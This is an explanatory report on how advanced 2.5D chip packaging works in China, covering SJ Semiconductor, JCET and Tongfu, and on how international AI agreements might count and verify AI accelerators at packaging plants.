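# Declaring China's advanced chip packaging capacity: JCET, Tongfu, SJ Semiconductor and in-house lines

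## What advanced packaging is and why an AI agreement might count chips there

Advanced packaging is the stage of chipmaking that joins several separately made pieces of silicon into one working component. Most of the processors that companies buy to train and run large AI models go through it. In China, merchant firms such as JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and SJ Semiconductor package and test chips for outside customers, while in-house lines each serve a single chip designer, foundry or memory maker. Researchers who draft international agreements on AI want states to account for the AI chips they produce, and several of these researchers include packaging among the steps to monitor. No such agreement is in force. If one were, China might have to formally declare its packaging plants and what they can make, and other states would want to know how well they could count AI chips from that declaration.

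### From wafer to server

An accelerator is a finished, packaged chip built for AI computation. Its production starts at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry builds circuits on a silicon wafer, which is then cut into pieces called dies. The logic die, or processor, does the arithmetic. Memory makers separately produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), vertical stacks of memory dies.

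The packaging plant sets the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin wired layer that connects them. It mounts the interposer on a substrate, a larger board-like base that connects the package to a circuit board. This arrangement is known as 2.5D packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that dominates the field, calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. A final test identifies the working units, and the yield is the share of units started that pass. Server makers then fit the accelerators to boards and build the machines that go into data centres.

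Several companies usually help make one chip. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes Nvidia's supply chain, in which TSMC may make the processor die, while SK hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory. CoWoS packaging then joins the two, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai or Wistron assemble the systems.

For decades, packaging was a routine step that protected the chip and connected it electrically to the board. According to a late-2026 wire report carried by NDTV, that changed when shrinking transistors became harder and more expensive, so designers turned to combining chips instead. Some processors now integrate ten or more chips, sometimes as many as twenty. AI chips gain the most because they move so much data between processor and memory. Demand for them now exceeds the available packaging capacity,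 and former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger estimates that advanced packaging could eventually make up as much as half of a chip product's value.

### Why count at the packaging plant

An AI agreement might count chips at the factory because they are hard to find later. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch could place 15% in identified facilities. It could trace 15.7 million to an owning company, and it attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Epoch searched only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency would do better, but it would still fail to locate a great many chips.

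Counting new chips as they are made reduces that problem. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored facility, states need to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement begins. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips from manufacture over searching for secret data centres. They expect advances in distributed training to let scattered sites work as one, and note that AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two jobs: checking the uses of computing power that a state declares, and establishing that there are no undeclared ones. A production count helps only with the second job, because it cannot show what anyone runs on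 the chips.

One reason to count chips at the packaging plant rather than the foundry is that the packaging plant joins the processor die to its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that inspectors would struggle to judge a chip's function and capabilities from its outward characteristics, but add that current AI chips are recognisable by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The product first has both features at the packaging plant. Another reason is that accelerators leave the packaging line as separate units, each of which has to pass a test and could take a serial number, whereas an inspector who counts wafers at a foundry has to guess how many good dies each one held.

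Verifiers also like packaging because few plants do it, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Koopmanschap and Barten base the claim on TSMC, whose CoWoS has "no current alternative at comparable scale or yield". That may be true of the world market, though the market is changing. According to the report on NDTV, AMD has formed packaging partnerships with three Taiwanese suppliers, and an unnamed executive said Nvidia is putting billions of dollars of financing into CoWoS capacity at Siliconware, a Taiwanese packaging firm. TSMC's position is also little guide to China, where Scher and colleagues acknowledge an emerging domestic supply chain, so the number of plants that matter there has to be established firm by firm.

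### Capacity, throughput and finished accelerators

A state reporting on its packaging plants could declare three different quantities. They are easy to confuse, and they answer different questions.

Capacity is the most a line could process in a period, usually given in 300 mm wafers a month, so it doesn't show whether the line produced anything. If the state has declared every line accurately, the capacity figures set an upper limit on how many accelerators it can add in a year. Other governments can also use them to judge how fast the stock could grow if the agreement broke down.

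Throughput is the number of wafers the line actually processed. It shows how heavily the plant was used, and a sudden rise would give other states a reason to ask questions. But the number of accelerators per wafer varies. Larger packages mean fewer per wafer, some units fail, and the line may spend part of the month on chips unrelated to AI.

An agreement on AI chips would ultimately need the number of finished accelerators, because it can be matched against arrivals at data centres. The model of each chip would have to be declared too. Scher and colleagues set their limits in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, and ten thousand weak chips provide less capacity than ten thousand strong ones. The number of finished accelerators is probably the easiest of the three figures to falsify, and it reveals little about what the plant could make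 next year.

Some invented numbers show how the three differ. Suppose a line can process 1,000 wafers a month, with 30 accelerators to a wafer, so its capacity is 30,000 accelerators a month. One month it runs 600 wafers and so starts 18,000 accelerators, of which 14,400 pass the final test, a yield of 80%. An operator who wanted to divert 3,000 good units could declare 11,400 finished accelerators and a yield of 63%. The declared capacity and throughput would still be true. Detecting the false declaration would require a material balance, which means counting the scrap and checking that opening stock plus receipts equals shipments plus scrap plus closing stock.

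The unit used to measure packaging capacity may also change. Powertech, another Taiwanese packaging firm, is investing in large rectangular panels in place of round wafers, and TSMC has built a pilot line for its own panel process. A treaty with capacity limits set in wafers a month would need a second unit fairly soon.

### What the proposals specify

The most explicit treaty text is a 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs to forestall artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The caps depend on knowing where the chips are, so Article VI covers chip production. A technical body would coordinate monitoring of every new AI chip from fabrication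 until its installation in a declared facility. The activities listed for monitoring are HBM and logic chip production, testing, packaging and assembly.

Two further provisions make packaging more important than its place in a list suggests. If monitoring a facility is not feasible, or nobody has set it up, AI chip production there has to stop until the technical body is satisfied. The draft also includes advanced-packaging tools in its definition of chip manufacturing equipment. Any sale or transfer of such equipment, even within one country, would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. If read literally, this means a Chinese toolmaker could not sell a machine for packaging AI chips to a Chinese plant without American consent, and American toolmakers would likewise need Chinese consent for domestic sales. It is hard to imagine either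 government accepting the clause as it stands.

The draft barely specifies what a packaging plant would have to report. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definitions of AI chips, production facilities and "relevant hardware" to an annex, along with the monitoring methods and the final list of activities. The only detailed inventory in the articles on chips applies further downstream, to finished accelerators in data centres. Within 120 days, each party would submit a register of its chip clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. A packaging declaration would have to be reconciled with this register.

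The annex would also have to settle whether the agreement restricts output or capacity. Article VI lets the Executive Council limit the total annual production of AI chips, and its stated purpose is to prevent a build-up of excess production capacity. A limit on output does not prevent that, because a plant that runs at a third of its capacity to stay under the limit can triple its output once its government withdraws. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers rejected units. Article V treats broken and defective AI chips as functional until the technical body has certified their destruction. That would close the scrap loophole in the invented example above, but only if a unit that fails its final test counts as an AI chip.

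The survey by Scher and Thiergart is a catalogue of methods, with no treaty language, and three of its entries bear on production:

- a registry, in which key parts of the chip supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier;
- chain of custody, under which firms document the transfer and storage of components along the supply chain;
- physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs (chip fabrication plants), to check among other things that they "have the manufacturing capacity claimed".

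Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections as highly feasible within a year. They have low confidence in most of their ratings, all of which assume political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks. None of the three entries sets terms for packaging plants. A registry built around bottlenecks would presumably include them, and chain of custody would cover the dies and memory stacks that arrive there, but the survey leaves the details of production tracking to future work. According to the survey, fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and the chips "undergo further development", which includes packaging, before they ship.

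Other work also focuses on the foundry. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a hypothetical regime with accountancy reports on AI chips at cutting-edge fabs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending inspectors to semiconductor plants to determine how many chips they produce, and suggests that floor area or the number of lithography machines could bound the total. Applied to a foundry, this kind of capacity estimate gives a maximum number of dies but doesn't show how many became accelerators.

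Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which six include some form of chip production tracking, three include fab inspections and two include production caps. They say every new chip should be tracked through stages that include packaging, and they judge such a regime technically sufficient today. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, which are likely to be most of the difficulty for a packaging plant with confidential customers.

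### Where negotiations stand

As of late November 2026, no agreement in force obliges a state to declare its AI chip production, and the talks under way between Washington and Beijing do not cover this. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would open a dialogue and meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general; the draft treaty uses the term more narrowly.) *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes official texts from each side, which provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about incidents.

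In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19 (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes even that understanding.

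A duty to declare packaging plants would go far beyond any of this. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

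## How a 2.5D packaging line works and what can be counted at each step

A 2.5D packaging line turns processor wafers, HBM stacks and substrates into finished accelerators. An inspector could count whole wafers at first, then single dies, then wafers with dies mounted on them, and finally separate packages. The "2.5" refers to the interposer, which carries wiring but no transistors, whereas in a 3D package working dies sit on top of one another.

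The steps from the interposer to the substrate in the table below follow the description of CoWoS-S, TSMC's main version, in *AI Expansion*, from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis. Other plants do some steps in a different order.

| Step | What enters | What leaves | What the plant scraps | Record it probably keeps anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumping | Processor wafers from a foundry | The same wafers with solder bumps | Broken or badly plated wafers | Wafers received and returned, by customer |
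| Probing | Bumped wafers | Wafers with a map of good dies | Dies that fail | Test result for each die |
| Interposer making | Blank silicon wafers | Wafers of interposers, still thick | Defective interposers | Wafers started, inspection results |
| Bonding | Interposer wafers, good dies, HBM stacks | Wafers with dies attached | Damaged dies and stacks | Placement log, HBM drawn from stock |
| Underfill and moulding | Wafers with dies attached | Wafers encased in resin | Badly warped or cracked wafers | Lot history, resin batches |
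| Thinning and back-side bumping | Moulded wafers | Thin wafers with contacts on both sides | Broken wafers, with every die on them | Thickness and inspection results |
| Cutting | Thinned wafers | Separate modules | Chipped modules, wafer edges | Modules per wafer |
| Substrate mounting | Modules, substrates, lids | Complete packages | Packages with bad joints | Substrates drawn from stock, package markings |
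| Final test | Complete packages | Working accelerators | Failed packages | Test result for each unit |

The last column is the least certain because Chinese packaging firms publish little about how they track their lots, though chip plants generally do so by computer. SJ Semiconductor's *2026年半年度报告* (2026), the company's unaudited half-year report, describes automated systems that process test results, and a project still in development to combine test data from several sources. The other entries are records that a plant would almost certainly need to operate or bill its customers.

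### Bumping and probing the processor wafer

The dies on a foundry's wafer have circuits but no contacts suited to mounting them face down. To add these contacts, the packaging plant sputters a thin metal film over the wafer, prints a pattern by lithography, electroplates metal into the openings and etches away the surplus film. This leaves each die with a dense grid of solder-tipped bumps. SJ Semiconductor can make microbumps 12 µm across and 20 µm apart, centre to centre (a µm is a thousandth of a millimetre), and one die can carry several hundred thousand of them.

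A square grid at 20 µm spacing gives 2,500 connections per square millimetre. The finest spacing the company supports in its large substrate-mounted packages is 130 µm, which gives about 59. Interposers exist because of this difference. The processor and memory exchange data through the dense bumps, and only power and external data have to pass through the coarse ones.

In probing, a machine touches fine needles to every die and checks its voltages, currents, timing and functions. Plants test carefully because one bad die can ruin a whole package. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a TSMC test package with three logic dies and eight HBM stacks. If each of those eleven parts had a 95% chance of working, only 57% of the packages would be free of bad parts. Even at 99%, the figure would be 90%.

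So a plant has good commercial reasons to know how many working processor dies it holds. That count doesn't give the number of accelerators, because some designs use one processor die and others use several. The total number of wafers bumped or probed is an even poorer guide, since SJ Semiconductor does the same work on phone processors, radio chips, power-management chips and fingerprint sensors. A declaration at this step would have to break the wafers down by product. It helps that customers supply the wafers and pay the company a processing fee, which gives both sides a reason to record how many were handed over.

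### Making the interposer

Making an interposer looks more like chipmaking than traditional packaging. As SemiAnalysis describes it, the manufacturer starts with a blank silicon wafer, prints a pattern of small openings and etches deep, narrow holes. It lines the holes with insulation and a barrier metal, then fills them with copper. The filled holes are the through-silicon vias, which will later carry power and signals down to the substrate. At this stage they are blind, meaning they stop partway through the wafer.

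The manufacturer then builds the wiring layers that connect the dies to each other. For each layer, it deposits an insulator, etches channels into it, fills them with copper and polishes the surface flat. Finally, it adds solder-tipped copper pillars that will meet the bumps on the dies.

The main difficulty in making an interposer is its size. A lithography scanner exposes a wafer one field at a time, and Hu and colleagues give the largest field as 25.52 by 32.52 mm, or about 830 mm². The industry calls this area one reticle. A larger interposer needs several exposures, which the manufacturer has to stitch together precisely enough that the wires meet at the borders. TSMC used four masks to make an interposer of about 2,500 mm², or three reticles.

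The layout fixes how many interposers fit on a wafer, so the number of wafers started sets an upper limit on how many are made. The limit is useful only if the state declares every source of interposers, and some sources are not packaging plants. According to SemiAnalysis, packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor have to buy theirs from a foundry such as UMC. SJ Semiconductor appears to do more of the work itself, since it lists via-making as a basic process of its trade and claims to stitch several masks together when it makes large interposers. It has also developed tests for bare interposers. A plant that tests at this point can avoid putting expensive dies on defective interposers, so some interposers will never become accelerators.

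### Bonding the dies and the memory

In the bonding step, a machine places the good processor dies and finished HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer, which the plant has coated with flux. An oven melts the solder and joins the bumps to the pads. The plant then cleans off the flux, fills the narrow gap under the dies with resin to protect the joints (underfill) and bakes the resin. Finally, it encases the dies in a second resin (moulding) and grinds the top smooth.

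An inspector can check the declared number of units against the HBM used, because each accelerator model takes a fixed number of stacks. If a model needs eight stacks and the plant has drawn 80,000 from its stock, the plant can have started at most 10,000 units. If it declared only 7,000, it would have to account for the other 24,000 stacks.

Some of the explanation will be genuine scrap. Once the underfill has hardened, a plant can't easily remove one die, so a single bad joint usually means scrapping working processors and memory too. A box of rejects from this stage is worth far more than a box of dies that failed probing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a rule on broken AI chips, but it doesn't specify whether unfinished assemblies count as chips.

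### Thinning, the temporary carrier and cutting

The vias are still buried, so the plant turns the moulded wafer over and grinds the interposer down to about 100 µm, until the copper appears on the back. It then adds larger solder bumps on that side to connect to the substrate.

Silicon that thin bends and cracks easily. In the sequence SemiAnalysis describes, the dies and resin on top may stiffen the wafer enough that it needs no other support. Otherwise, the plant glues the wafer to a temporary carrier, usually another wafer, and detaches it afterward. SJ Semiconductor says it uses such carriers to reduce breakage.

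Carriers also allow other orders of assembly, and these matter for counting:

- Woychik describes a sequence in which the manufacturer glues the thick interposer wafer to a carrier before any dies are on it, thins and bumps it, releases it and cuts it into bare interposers.
- In a variant covered by Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2016), the plant cuts the interposers first, fixes them to a silicon carrier and then bonds the dies to them.
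- In chip-on-substrate assembly, the plant mounts a finished interposer on the substrate first and adds the dies last. The flow in Chip Scale Review's *TSV Package Architectures and Trade Offs* (2016) includes an interim test.

A declared figure for "units cut" would mean different things on different lines. Cutting produces modules that already hold a processor and its memory on a chip-on-wafer line like TSMC's, but bare interposers on the other lines.

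### Mounting on the substrate and final test

The plant now turns each module over onto its substrate, melts the solder, adds more underfill and fits a stiffening ring or a lid. Semiconductor Digest treats this stage as ordinary flip-chip assembly, which is how large processors are usually mounted face down. SJ Semiconductor can mount silicon of 50 by 50 mm or more, in packages of 75 by 75 mm or more. Silicon of 50 by 50 mm has an area of 2,500 mm², which is consistent with the three-reticle interposers the company claims elsewhere.

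Each package takes one substrate, so the number of large substrates a plant buys gives another upper limit on how many 2.5D packages it can make. The actual number may be lower because plants also buy spares and use similar substrates for server processors and network chips.

Final test checks the whole package under electrical load. Accelerators draw so much power that they need special test equipment, and SJ Semiconductor is developing platforms rated at 500 and 1,200 watts. A chip designer can switch off a few faulty cores and sell the unit as a weaker model, so a declaration would have to give each unit's grade, not just whether it passed.

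### Silicon, organic and bridge interposers

The silicon interposer is the oldest of three types in use. The second replaces silicon with an organic redistribution layer, in which copper wires run through polymer. The third embeds small silicon bridges in moulding resin only where neighbouring dies need dense wiring. SJ Semiconductor has a version of each, and TSMC's product page *CoWoS®* gives figures for comparison.

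| Type | SJ Semiconductor, mid-2026 | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposer | SmartPoser-Si: about 3 reticles, large-scale production | CoWoS-S: 3.3 reticles, in production since 2012 |
| Organic redistribution layer | SmartPoser-RDL: wires down to 2 µm wide, small trial runs | CoWoS-R: wires down to 2 µm wide, volume production since 2023 |
| Embedded silicon bridge | SmartPoser-BD: process verified, no volume production | CoWoS-L: 3.5 reticles, volume production since 2024 |

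SJ Semiconductor's silicon interposers are close to TSMC's in size. The company claims to be in the same technological generation as the world leaders, and the sizes are consistent with that, though size doesn't measure yield or cost. It lags in the other two types, which TSMC recommends for anything above 3.3 reticles and brought into volume production about three and two years ago, respectively. A Chinese designer who wants a much larger accelerator can't yet get it from SJ Semiconductor in quantity.

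Making the silicon larger is unattractive because a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of flawless pieces is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area in square centimetres. With an invented D of 0.01, 78% of three-reticle interposers (25 cm²) would be flawless, but only 61% of six-reticle ones (50 cm²). For 1 cm² bridges the share would be 99%, and the plant can discard the bad ones before embedding them. Hu and colleagues add that very large silicon interposers slow lithography and make stitching harder to control, and that few fit on each wafer.

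For CoWoS-L, TSMC first builds copper posts on a carrier wafer and sets tested bridges among them. It then fills the gaps with resin, polishes the surface and adds a wiring layer before bonding the processor and memory. The test package that Hu and colleagues describe has more than ten bridges, so an inspector who counted silicon pieces instead of packages would badly inflate the total. Organic interposers avoid both the large piece of silicon and the bridges. However, their wiring is much coarser than silicon's, which makes the layout harder (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*).

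Chinese companies' descriptions of how mature their processes are need careful reading. SJ Semiconductor says the bridge version has completed full-process verification, but its list of research projects has the first generation still in debugging and verification, with full verification of structure, electrical behaviour and reliability as the goal. The company also reports developing a process for six-reticle bridge packages, which it presents as a basis for bringing in customers' products. Apart from samples, none of this is output that a declaration would need to include today. JCET says its XDFOI technology, which covers 2D, 2.5D and 3D packages, is in "stable mass production". That could be true even if most of the volume were in the simpler packages, so it doesn't show that JCET packages accelerators on a large scale.

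Intel's EMIB-T, which Ahmad and colleagues consider the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators, places the bridges in the substrate. A plant using this method has no interposer wafers to declare or cut into modules.

### 3D stacking

A plant can also stack working dies on top of each other, either instead of placing them side by side or in combination with that arrangement. The dies can be joined with microbumps, which are small solder contacts. SJ Semiconductor has a microbump version with a spacing of 20 µm or less in large-scale production. Hybrid bonding joins copper directly to copper, without solder. At the company's stated spacing of 10 µm or less, it allows at least 10,000 connections per square millimetre. SJ Semiconductor gives the hybrid-bonded version the same label as the bridge version, and the project list again shows it as still in verification.

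Stacking hides dies from view, so a count of visible dies would be too low. In chip-to-wafer bonding, the plant places dies that have already passed their tests. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, it joins two whole wafers, including any bad dies, and learns afterwards how many pairs work. Estimating the number of working pairs from a count of bonded wafers would therefore require a yield figure that outsiders would find hard to judge.

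### What "packaging capacity" measures

Several firms may work on one accelerator. One may bump the processor wafers, another bond the dies, a third mount the modules and a fourth do the final test. Chip Scale Review describes a division of labour in which a foundry makes the interposer with its blind vias, and a packaging firm exposes the vias and adds the bumps. *Development of 2.5D and 3D IC Fabrication and Assembly Technologies* (2015), a conference presentation, notes that some chip-to-wafer sequences require a round trip to the wafer fab.

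A plant that does only one of these steps could truthfully declare "packaging capacity". A country's plants might be able to bump enough processor dies for 50,000 accelerators a month, make interposers for 30,000, bond 20,000 and mount 100,000 on substrates. These figures add up to 200,000, but the country could make only 20,000 accelerators a month, because every one has to go through bonding. If it doubled its bonding capacity, it could make 30,000, because interposers would then be the limit.

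A capacity of a thousand wafers a month refers to processor wafers at a bumping plant but interposer wafers at a bonding plant, and the two yield different numbers of accelerators. A usable declaration would state the step, the type of wafer and the products, and name the plants that supply the line and those that receive its output.

### Tools and materials shared with other chips

Most of the machinery has other uses. The tools that etch, coat, plate and polish an interposer are also used in ordinary chipmaking. SJ Semiconductor uses bumping and probing equipment on almost every kind of chip it handles. Reflow ovens, substrate-mounting lines and bonders that place dies face down are also used to package ordinary processors, as are underfill and moulding resins.

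The organic version overlaps with phone chip packaging. SJ Semiconductor gives the same wiring specification, 2 µm lines in up to six metal layers, for its organic interposers and for a stacked package aimed at consumer electronics, handheld devices and wearables. The same equipment could presumably make both, provided it can handle the larger interposers. Bridges aren't unique to AI either. Intel uses them in Granite Rapids, a server processor, according to Ahmad and colleagues, who also report Samsung's work on hybrid bonding inside HBM stacks.

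Other equipment is more specific, though none of it is exclusive to accelerators:

- lithography set up to stitch interposers of several reticles;
- temporary bonding and release tools for very thin wafers, which memory makers also need for HBM;
- bonders that can place many dies and HBM stacks accurately on one large interposer;
- test equipment for packages that draw hundreds of watts or more.

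HBM is the material most specific to accelerators, followed by large substrates. Even a complete 2.5D line doesn't prove that a plant makes accelerators. The products that TSMC lists for CoWoS include a Xilinx programmable chip from 2012, Fujitsu's A64FX supercomputer processor and several network chips. A ban or consent rule based on packaging tools, such as the one in the draft treaty, would therefore affect a large part of the ordinary chip industry. Counting products would affect that industry less, but it requires access to the line.

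### Where to count

An inspector can get the cleanest count at the first step where a separate unit contains both the processor and its HBM. On a chip-on-wafer line, this is when the wafer is cut into modules. Each module can become one accelerator, unless the design puts two modules on one substrate. The count excludes phone chips and most ordinary processors, because they carry no HBM. The inspector can compare the number of modules with the interposer wafers used and the HBM drawn from stock, without relying on the operator's reported yield at final test.

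A count taken only at final test can be falsified, because by then the operator knows which units work and can write off good ones as failures. Modules could also leave the plant before the test. After cutting, the remaining work is ordinary flip-chip assembly, which many plants can do, so a missing module could be made into an accelerator elsewhere. If the plant numbers every module at cutting, it must later present either a working accelerator or a failed package for each number. The final test then gives the number of finished accelerators, and the count at cutting limits how far the operator can falsify it.

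This doesn't work on every line. In chip-on-substrate assembly and in Intel's method, processor and memory first come together on the substrate, so the inspector would have to count at the machine that bonds them there. 3D packages with memory stacked on the processor may have no separate HBM to check against. SJ Semiconductor's half-year report doesn't make clear the order of assembly on its silicon-interposer line, which inspectors would need to know before choosing a counting point.

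## JCET, Tongfu and SJ Semiconductor: who packages accelerators for outside customers

Most of the 2.5D packaging that mainland Chinese firms sell to outside customers appears to come from SJ Semiconductor, and practically all of that firm's revenue comes from one subsidiary in Jiangyin, a city in Jiangsu province. JCET and Tongfu are several times larger, but they mostly do other kinds of packaging, and there is much less evidence that either packages accelerators for Chinese designers in large numbers. An inspector counting accelerators at plants that serve outside customers would therefore start in Jiangyin, where JCET also has a plant for high-end packages. That concentration may not last, because all three firms are building new capacity, much of it due around 2028.

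### SJ Semiconductor: origin and owners

SJ Semiconductor began in 2014 as a joint venture between JCET and SMIC, China's leading foundry. It started by bumping 12-inch wafers, a step mainland China lacked at the time, according to 鉅亨網's *中國封測龍頭盛合晶微登陸科創板 上市首日大漲逾289%* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the company's stock-market debut.

SJ Semiconductor's founders, SMIC and JCET, are no longer shareholders. SMIC sold its 55.87% stake in 2021 for US$397 million, according to *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (陈 and 李, 2025), a digest of SJ Semiconductor's prospectus by two brokerage analysts. JCET left the same year, according to *陸封測四哥盛合晶微上市 飆漲2.8倍 市值衝上6,583億元 超車長電* (聯合新聞網, 2026).

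Many observers saw SMIC's sale of SJ Semiconductor as an attempt to keep the company out of reach of US restrictions, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips*. But the US Commerce Department had already put SJ Semiconductor on its Entity List in December 2020, so suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods. The two companies have continued to cooperate closely in manufacturing and packaging, so the sale isn't evidence that the flow of wafers between them changed.

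Nobody controls SJ Semiconductor today. According to 盛合晶微's *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), the announcement published under its Chinese name when it listed in Shanghai in April 2026, the largest shareholder was an industrial fund from Wuxi, with 10.89% before the share issue. The next four shareholders or groups held between 5% and 10% each. Each of the five nominates one director, and the chief executive and three independent directors fill the remaining seats. The Star also counts the state's national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, among the company's backers.

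The group's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but that would hardly complicate a declaration, because a state would presumably list the plants on its territory regardless of who owned them. The lack of a controlling shareholder matters more in practice, because no other company consolidates SJ Semiconductor's results and outsiders depend mainly on its own filings.

### How much of China's 2.5D work it does

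The company reports 2.5D packaging as part of multi-die packaging, a category that also includes 3D stacking and a stacked package for phones and watches. Revenue from this category grew about 24-fold between 2022 and 2024 and has since levelled off. The figures below up to mid-2025 come from the digest by 陈 and 李 and the listing announcement, and the 2026 figures come from the half-year report.

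| Period | Total revenue (RMB) | Multi-die packaging (RMB) | Multi-die share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.63 billion | 86 million | 5% |
| 2023 | 3.04 billion | 745 million | 25% |
| 2024 | 4.71 billion | 2.08 billion | 44% |
| First half of 2025 | 3.18 billion | 1.78 billion | 56% |
| First half of 2026 | 3.41 billion | 1.83 billion | 54% |

SJ Semiconductor's multi-die revenue rose only 2.6% year on year in the first half of 2026, during a boom in demand for AI chips. The company says that core materials for multi-die packaging, which it does not name, are in tight supply, and it lists limited capacity for advanced wafers as one of the factors that could hold back demand. Over the same six months, its construction in progress fell from RMB 2.24 billion to RMB 1.44 billion, mainly because new equipment went into use. So capacity probably grew while output hardly did. Lower prices or a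 different product mix could explain part of the gap, but estimating the company's accelerator output from its capacity could still give a figure that is much too high.

The best-known measure of the company's position is its share of mainland China's 2.5D packaging revenue, which was about 85% in 2024 according to 灼识咨询, a consultancy cited in the prospectus. Revenue share is of little use for measuring in-house lines, which may not bill anybody.

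The consultancy's figure does allow a rough check on the other merchant firms. If all of SJ Semiconductor's RMB 2.08 billion of multi-die revenue in 2024 came from 2.5D work, the whole mainland market was worth about RMB 2.45 billion, and the other firms together earned about RMB 370 million. If some of the 2.08 billion came from phone packages, the others earned less than that. JCET's total revenue in 2024 was about RMB 36 billion, so if the consultancy is right, JCET's 2.5D packaging on the mainland can't have been much more than 1% of its revenue. But the figure is two years old, and JCET has since brought a new plant into production.

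The press report *先進封測擴產引過剩疑慮 陸封測龍頭稱按需求規劃產能* (聯合新聞網, 2026) calls SJ Semiconductor the only mainland company that produces silicon-based 2.5D packages in large volume, while the company claims only to be "one of" the earliest and largest. Both could be true if its rivals' 2.5D work uses organic interposers or stays at low volume. The company's wording is safer to rely on because it appears in a filing whose accuracy the directors guarantee, and a company trying to impress investors had good reason to write "only" if it could. Its listing announcement says that JCET, Tongfu and Huatian are still building their positions in multi-die packaging, but this is a rival's account and does not say that they produce nothing.

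### Who its customers are

One customer accounted for 74.40% of SJ Semiconductor's sales in the first half of 2025, up from 40.56% in 2022, and the top five together accounted for 90.87%. The listing announcement doesn't name any of them. According to 聯合新聞網, which gives no source, the largest is Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators, and SJ Semiconductor also serves Hygon and Cambricon, two other Chinese AI chip designers.

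The identification is plausible, but the report goes too far in treating the 74% as revenue from Ascend. The customer spent about RMB 2.36 billion in those six months, while all of SJ Semiconductor's multi-die packaging brought in only RMB 1.78 billion. At least RMB 580 million of the customer's spending must therefore have gone to other services, such as bumping and probing, which SJ Semiconductor also performs on phone processors. Some of that work may have been on accelerator dies that another plant then packaged. The customer's total spending would therefore be a poor basis for estimating how many Ascend accelerators were packaged in Jiangyin.

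This dependence on one customer could make verification easier. If the customer is a single accelerator designer, its purchase records would cover most of what the plant ships, and an inspector could compare them with the plant's own records. The dependence also means that output could fall suddenly for commercial reasons. The company warns that losing orders from its largest customer could make it unprofitable.

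### Capacity and new plants

SJ Semiconductor's prospectus gives targets for two projects at its existing site, as 陈 and 李 report them:

- RMB 8.4 billion for 16,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging, plus 80,000 wafers a month of bumping;
- a second project for 4,000 wafers a month of 3D stacking.

Both figures are additions at full production, not the company's present capacity. Some of the 16,000 may already be running, because Jiangsu has listed the project as a major investment since 2023. The figure covers both 2.5D packages and the stacked type used in phones, so it is an upper limit on what the project could add for accelerators. The company spends heavily to expand. In 2024, it paid RMB 4.37 billion for plant, equipment and other long-term assets, nearly as much as its revenue for the year.

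The company began building two more plants in 2026. The first, on new land in Jiangyin, broke ground on May 12 and will cost about RMB 9.8 billion. It will expand all three of the company's businesses (bumping and probing, wafer-level packaging, and multi-die packaging). The second, in the Lingang area of Shanghai, broke ground on June 29 and will cost about RMB 10 billion. It is meant for volume production of 3D stacks. Once it opens, any count of the company's capacity will have to include Shanghai as well as Jiangyin.

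The half-year report gives no wafer capacity for the investment in either plant. If capacity at the Jiangyin plant cost the same as in the earlier project, RMB 9.8 billion would pay for nearly 19,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging. This estimate is little better than a guess, because the new site needs its own buildings, prices change and the company hasn't said how it will divide the money among its three businesses.

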